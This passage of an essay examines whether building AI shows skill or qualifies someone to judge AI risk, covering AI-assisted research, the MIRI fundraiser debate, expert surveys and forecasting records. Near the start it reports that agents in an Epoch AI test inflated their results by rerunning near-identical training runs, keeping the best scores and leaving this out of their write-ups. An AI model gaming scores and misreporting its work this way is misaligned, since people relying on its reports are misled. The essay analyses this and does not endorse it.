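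One of the agents even supplied a single script that regenerated all the results in its paper. Such a script used to be a sign of a careful researcher, because tidying up code for others is tedious, but an agent can now produce one for a paper that experts reject. Anyone judging an AI-assisted research repository should therefore spend less time on whether the code runs, and more on whether the data suit the question and whether the author tested each idea fairly.

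*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a more measurable goal. The agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training that improved on a strong existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods.

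Both agents exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so if a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up barely mentioned those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its extra runs.

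Many people now publish work that agents did. Someone who uploads an agent's code and write-up without checking them may make false claims in good faith. If a person's AI-assisted results keep turning out to be right, that is some evidence that they can tell a real improvement from a lucky run.

Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. Owen and Bye report that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in training, still couldn't fully match it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

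But agents are improving quickly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for running trained models. For now, good code of that kind is therefore better evidence of human skill than a well-monitored training run.

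### Evidence that is harder to delegate

Interviewing candidates about their projects can restore much of what a project showed before AI could write the code. Suppose that, among candidates with a project, 80% of the able ones and 20% of the others can explain its design well in a live conversation. Of the 300 candidates with a project, 80 able ones and 40 others would pass, so a candidate who passes has a 67% chance of being able, almost as high as the 71% for a candidate with a project before AI.

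The conversation tests whether the candidate understands the code, not whether they wrote it. Someone who had an agent write the program and then studied it closely might pass, which would be fine for many jobs. The best questions are about things the finished code doesn't contain, such as which designs the candidate rejected or what would break with a hundred times as many users. The interviewer should ask them in person if possible, because a candidate on a video call can read answers from an AI model.

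Long maintenance is also hard to imitate, although agents can easily produce some signs of it. An agent can add a small change to a repository every day, so frequent activity is now very weak evidence. But nobody can quickly build up five years of use. When people have relied on a project for that long, its maintainers have had to handle changes in other software and awkward requests.

Older work avoids much of the problem. GitHub first offered its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to a limited group in 2021, so anything finished before then is almost certainly human work. People can fake commit dates, though, because Git, the software that records commits, accepts any date. A package's release date on a public download site is harder to fake, as is an old discussion in which other people mention the code.

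Relying on older work disadvantages young people, who don't have any. The original version of Hume's test helped Anthropic hire excellent engineers straight from university. If employers replace such tests with evidence from before 2021, they will miss people like that. Older candidates may also have lost the skills their early work shows.

Choosing a good problem may be evidence of research ability, but AI may be able to help with this too. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the research questions, and Epoch AI also set the goal in its test, so neither study measured how well agents choose what to work on. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage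 in ideas would last. Outsiders may also never find out whose idea something was, because ideas leave fewer traces than code.

The best protection against exaggerated claims is for other people to reproduce the results. Independent researchers should try the method on new data, preferably with their own code, because rerunning the author's script will repeat any mistake in the data or the choice of test. If the method still works, the result is probably real, whether a person or an AI produced it. That is enough for people who only want to use the method, but an employer still has to find out what the applicant contributed.

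### Is directing AI the relevant skill?

Some people would reply that it matters little whether someone typed the code themselves, because the skill worth having today is getting good work out of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives this argument some support. It describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue". The work Hume describes at Anthropic has moved in the same direction.

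The reply is mostly right when someone claims they can deliver working software. If a person regularly produces reliable programs with AI, an employer has little reason to care who wrote each line. Directing agents also seems to take skill, since the people Asdaque and colleagues studied all used agents, but their success varied widely. The reply is much less convincing when someone claims to understand how a system works, because an agent can build a system that its owner doesn't understand.

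A finished project is hard to interpret even when someone claims only to direct AI well, because it reflects the model's ability as well as the person's. An employer could separate the two by giving every candidate the same model, budget and task, then running the model alone several times for comparison. Candidates would get credit only for improving on those solo runs. METR's experiment also kept the task the same, but it varied the model instead of the person. The task would have to be long, because Hume found that a person may barely have time to contribute on a two-hour test.

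People who direct agents could also publish their session records alongside the code. Epoch AI's researchers could tell from the agents' transcripts that the agents knew they were inflating their scores. Session records would similarly let a reader see whether the person or the agent proposed the design, and which of them noticed the mistakes. The records can be very long, and people can leave out the embarrassing ones. But an applicant could point to a few places where they overruled the agent, and an interviewer could ask why.

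## Does skill at building AI make someone a better judge of its risks?

Even when it is clear who built a project, the project shows only that its author can build things. Many people go further and argue that nobody should believe claims about AI risk from someone who has never built an AI system. They reason that people who haven't built AI usually don't understand how it works, and that nobody can judge its dangers without that understanding. Each claim is true of some people and some dangers, but not all.

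The conclusion is also ambiguous. If a person lacks relevant expertise, listeners have less reason to accept a claim on that person's word alone. But the claim could still be true, and listeners can check the argument for it themselves.

### The exchange over MIRI's fundraiser

In late 2025, MIRI asked the public for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Yudkowsky has no training or engineering experience in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which trains large neural networks on data. The commenter added that some experts think he misunderstands its basics. MIRI argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. The commenter thought this depends on whether deep learning differs from human thinking in a way that makes it deadly, and that judging this requires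 a good understanding of deep learning.

A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on the type of AI. On this view, any system capable enough to end all wars would be very hard to make safe, and deep learning makes this harder because developers understand the resulting systems less well than they understand hand-written programs. The employee compared this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, which will predictably win even though its moves are hard to predict.

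The comparison explains how someone could be right about an outcome but wrong about how it will happen. But people are confident in Stockfish because it has won a huge number of games, and superintelligence has no such record. Another user pointed out that MIRI predicts human extinction, which is a much more specific claim than that AI will be hard to make safe. To support that prediction, MIRI has to rule out milder outcomes, such as an AI that makes a deal with people or one that has no goals of its own, and the user thought this would take detailed knowledge of real AI systems. This is a good objection, because a general argument about powerful agents can't establish which kind of agent a particular training method will produce.

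The employee also said that people who defer to experts should look at the balance of expert opinion and that this was fairly split, mentioning Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The commenter answered that Hinton shares the concern about extinction but, as far as the commenter knew, has never assessed Yudkowsky's technical competence. The commenter then asked for the names of prominent deep-learning experts who had vouched for that competence.

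The commenter was right to separate agreement with Yudkowsky from belief in his technical competence. An astronomer can agree with an amateur that a comet is approaching without believing that the amateur can calculate its orbit. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, endorsed the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, but that doesn't show that Yudkowsky is technically competent either. Hinton's concern does make Yudkowsky's competence less important for deciding whether to take the danger seriously, since Hinton's expertise in neural networks is well established. Yudkowsky's competence matters more for judging the claim that extinction is almost certain, which Hinton does not make.

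The commenter also recalled Yudkowsky saying around 2015 that symbolic AI, which follows rules written by people, was more likely than deep learning to reach human-level intelligence. Another user quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky said that old-fashioned symbolic systems would not get there even on "a computer the size of the moon". In January 2026 the commenter checked the old messages and added a warning that the recollection was unreliable. Better evidence that Yudkowsky underestimated neural networks comes from the reviewer Clara Collier, whom the commenter quoted. She says he was highly sceptical of them for years and has admitted the mistake. That mistake counts against his judgement of which methods would work, but much less against his general argument about goals.

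MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a final total of about $3.4 million including matched donations, or 56% of the target. Donors may have had many reasons to give or not, so the total isn't evidence for either side of the argument.

### Learning a field by talking to its experts

Years of conversation with a field's practitioners can teach a person to discuss their work competently with them. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who have studied this ability at Cardiff University, call it interactional expertise, and they call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. A science journalist or the manager of a large research project may have interactional expertise without being able to run an experiment. The first step of the argument, that people who haven't built AI don't understand it, overlooks this kind of knowledge.

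Collins, Evans and their colleagues tested the idea with imitation games. A judge with a certain skill or experience sends written questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who is pretending, and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people were very good at pretending to have normal colour vision, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People without perfect pitch were much worse at pretending to have it, since few of them had spent much time with people who have it.

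Collins also took such a test. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists as a sociologist for about 30 years but did no physics. He and a working physicist answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists compared the answers. Seven of the nine couldn't tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins's did.

The test was small, with nine judges and seven questions, and the questions required no calculations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could fully master the language of a skilled activity without taking part in it. Someone might also answer questions about familiar problems well but miss a new problem that a practitioner would spot at once.

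Even so, the experiments show that a person can understand a field well without a public engineering record. Few people could match Collins's three decades of conversation, and reading papers alone may not be enough. An imitation game would also answer the commenter's question about Yudkowsky better than collecting endorsements would. Deep-learning researchers could question him and a working engineer without knowing which was which. If they could reliably pick him out by his mistakes, that would be strong evidence for the commenter's view. If they couldn't, he probably understands the field as it is now, though he might still be a poor judge of where it is going.

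### Which claims need a builder?

The second step, that judging AI's dangers requires an understanding of how AI works, depends on the claim.

| Example of a claim | Most useful expertise | How much building AI helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishing a model for deceptive answers will teach it to hide its deception better | Training models and running experiments on them | A lot |
| A company will delay a profitable launch if its tests find a serious fault | Knowledge of the company, its incentives and similar cases in other industries | A little, mainly for people who have worked there |
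| An AI system with almost any goal will have a reason to avoid being shut down | Logic, decision theory and philosophy | Little for checking the reasoning, more for checking whether real models have goals in this sense |

The third claim is a version of instrumental convergence. A philosopher can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but may need an engineer's help to tell whether the premises fit an actual language model. An engineer who knows the model well may still make a mistake in the logic.

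An overall risk estimate combines all three kinds of claim. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, a 50% chance that such an AI would have dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it in time. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. An expert on training who convincingly lowered the second figure to 10% would reduce the total to 4%. An expert on how companies and governments respond to warnings might instead raise the third figure to 90%, which would raise the total to 36%. Either expert can change the total a lot without being qualified to estimate the other figures.

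Researchers have no agreed way to put a number on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each person's estimate as a subjective judgement about several things, including how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Building AI prepares someone well to judge the first two at most.

### Builders disagree with each other

Skill at building AI does not settle the question of its risks, because the best builders disagree widely. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could threaten human civilisation, while LeCun thinks the chance of this is effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates of 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100% for Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman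 Yampolskiy.

These figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. People define the catastrophe in different ways, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 0% and 50%. At least one of these accomplished builders must be badly wrong about how strong the evidence is. Skill at building AI could still help someone judge narrower claims about training, on which the three may agree much more.

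Builders also have their own interests. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The three work at Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks for AI agents and wants to automate ordinary jobs, and they mention critics who say their work will destroy the world. Besiroglu helped correct DeepMind's formula for planning training runs, so he is well qualified to dispute claims about training. But he and his co-authors would have to consider giving up their business if Yudkowsky were right. MIRI's staff have the opposite problem, since their organisation would have little purpose if the danger were small.

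Beliefs about risk also affect who becomes a builder. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to work on it, or may become a safety researcher. Engineers at AI companies would therefore tend to report less concern in a poll than safety researchers, even if neither group had learned anything about the danger from its work.

Field's survey found a difference of this kind. Participants rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5:

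| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field describes two broad views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People who knew more about AI safety were less likely to see it as a tool. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) thought that we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

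Field suggests that some experts may doubt the risks because they don't know the safety literature. It could also be that people who are already worried are more likely to read it. The connection is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also asked participants to read one of four short passages, three of them about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. This is slight evidence against ignorance being the main cause, although a short passage can't teach someone the literature.

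The last row of the table can be checked against later events. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were more inclined than the others to think that existing methods could produce such AI, despite knowing slightly less about machine learning. AI models have since produced groundbreaking mathematical results, which fit the safety researchers' answer better than the industry's, though mathematics is only one part of research. But most of the few safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship programme, so this is at best weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

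The groups agreed on some things. Of all participants, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Builders who dismiss the whole subject are therefore a minority, at least among people willing to answer such a survey.

### How well do experts predict?

Knowing how something works and predicting what will happen to it are different skills. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were little better than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue, and hardly more accurate within their own specialities than outside them.

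AI researchers may do better on AI, but their forecasts have not been very consistent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their median was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many of these researchers had no settled view, despite knowing how to build AI.

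In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. After the two groups had exchanged arguments for months, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Specialist knowledge apparently helped, but both groups were much too sceptical. The institute found that people who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so short-term accuracy is, at least so far, a poor way to settle this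 disagreement.

### Judging people by their past predictions

A forecaster's own record is more informative than the group they belong to. Ben Garfinkel made this case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, arguing that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has long thought about AI risk. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

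Garfinkel gives several examples besides Flare. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which builds machines out of individual atoms, to arrive by 2010 and probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power creating an AI that would rewrite itself and soon transform the world. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated several early arguments for AI risk as much stronger than they were.

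The 2008 prediction is the most relevant to building AI because it concerns what powerful AI would require. Frontier models have needed thousands of chips and huge amounts of text, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better. A small team could still make a breakthrough one day, but nothing like the predicted scenario has happened in the 18 years since. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

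Garfinkel openly called his examples cherry-picked, and several people objected. One defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that he had disavowed his early writings and that the institute had called its 2001 date "only a guess". The defender also still agreed with Yudkowsky about some of the later examples, and thought Garfinkel had counted open disputes as errors. A disowned prediction is still part of someone's record, but if the person has learned from it, that is a reason to expect fewer mistakes of the same kind. The later examples are weaker evidence because readers must agree with Garfinkel about AI risk to count them as mistakes.

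An alignment researcher objected that Garfinkel's method favours people who say little. The Brier score, a common scoring rule for forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 30% forecast scores 0.09. People who never make bold forecasts avoid terrible scores, but they may also never have an important new idea. The researcher thought that a mixed record came with doing original work, and that Yudkowsky's early work on AI risk was a reason to take his ideas seriously while correcting for overconfidence.

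Another researcher replied that the exact probability matters a lot to people making decisions. Suppose a charity can prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, the charity's work matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the work matters in half of all cases, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. The researcher had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and others guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%. At 95%, the work would still be only a tenth as valuable as at 50%.

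Both replies are reasonable because they are about different uses of an expert. A researcher who wants new ideas from an expert can tolerate many bad forecasts. A donor who adopts an expert's probabilities needs them to be well calibrated, meaning that things the expert calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

Garfinkel later accepted some of the criticism. He said he had not supported his main claim about deference well enough, and should have explained that he picked the examples that first came to mind after reading old documents. He also said he might drop one of the disputed examples. But he still thought that influential people's records deserved public discussion, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. That person may have believed the idea before there was good evidence, and may have become attached to it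 since.

A fairer test would be to collect every dated prediction that Yudkowsky, his critics and some leading builders have made about AI, and score them by the same rule. It would have to include his successes, such as recognising the importance of AI risk when few researchers took it seriously. It couldn't score the prediction of extinction, but it would show who tends to be overconfident and whether the builders do any better.

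### Testing the arguments directly

Readers can also examine the arguments themselves instead of deciding whom to trust. In 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, responded claim by claim to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky.

One of Pope's main targets was Yudkowsky's analogy between evolution and AI training. Yudkowsky argues that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and crave ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved. Similarly, developers may train an AI to pursue one goal and find that it has learned to pursue another.

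Pope replied that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how the brain learns but doesn't contain what a person learns in life. The genome is therefore like an AI's training code, and the connections between brain cells are like its weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights directly, but evolution can't edit what people have learned. Pope also compared ancient and modern people to two models trained separately on different data. The worry about AI is that a single trained model will behave differently in new situations. Two separately trained models would usually differ more than one model would across situations, so Pope thought the analogy made AI look less predictable than it is.

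Pope's knowledge of machine learning helped him find this objection, but a careful reader can follow it without having trained a model. Another reader found a different problem using only nutritional data. Yudkowsky had said that ice cream combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything in our ancestors' environment. The reader pointed out that an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is about 41% sugar and 50% fat, while typical ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. A defender of the analogy answered that the example now worked even better, because the appeal of ice cream was harder to predict than anyone had thought. That may be true, but an analogy can't be very strong evidence if people can defend it however its facts are corrected.

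Some of Pope's objections did depend on knowing the field. Yudkowsky had used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes, as an example of a complicated idea that could not have worked on the first try. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked on the first try, in less than a day. This is one mistake, but it bears on Yudkowsky's sense of how hard engineering is, which he uses to argue that alignment will be very hard.

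Another objection required only an understanding of probability. Yudkowsky had said that he must be wrong about something, but that a mistake in designing a rocket rarely makes it fly higher than planned. Pope answered that this is true of the engineer who designs the rocket, but that Yudkowsky is more like a critic who says the rocket will fail, and if the critic's reasons turn out to be wrong, the rocket's chances of success should usually go up.

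Pope misread Yudkowsky despite his expertise. When Yudkowsky said that current systems don't get smarter as they run, Pope thought he was talking about training and objected that models obviously improve while being trained. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a trained model answering questions. Pope acknowledged the misunderstanding, then argued that developers could already make models learn during use if they chose to.

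Pope's objections weaken several of Yudkowsky's arguments but don't show that AI is safe. Pope concluded from the ice-cream example that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, and he admitted that this is hard, partly because modern reward systems are themselves learned. Both views could explain why agents inflated their scores in Epoch AI's test. Yudkowsky could say that training had produced a goal nobody intended, and Pope could say that training had rewarded high scores regardless of how the agents got them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model without ever rewarding some harmful behaviour, then check whether the behaviour appeared anyway. Running this experiment would require someone who can train models, even if a philosopher proposed it.
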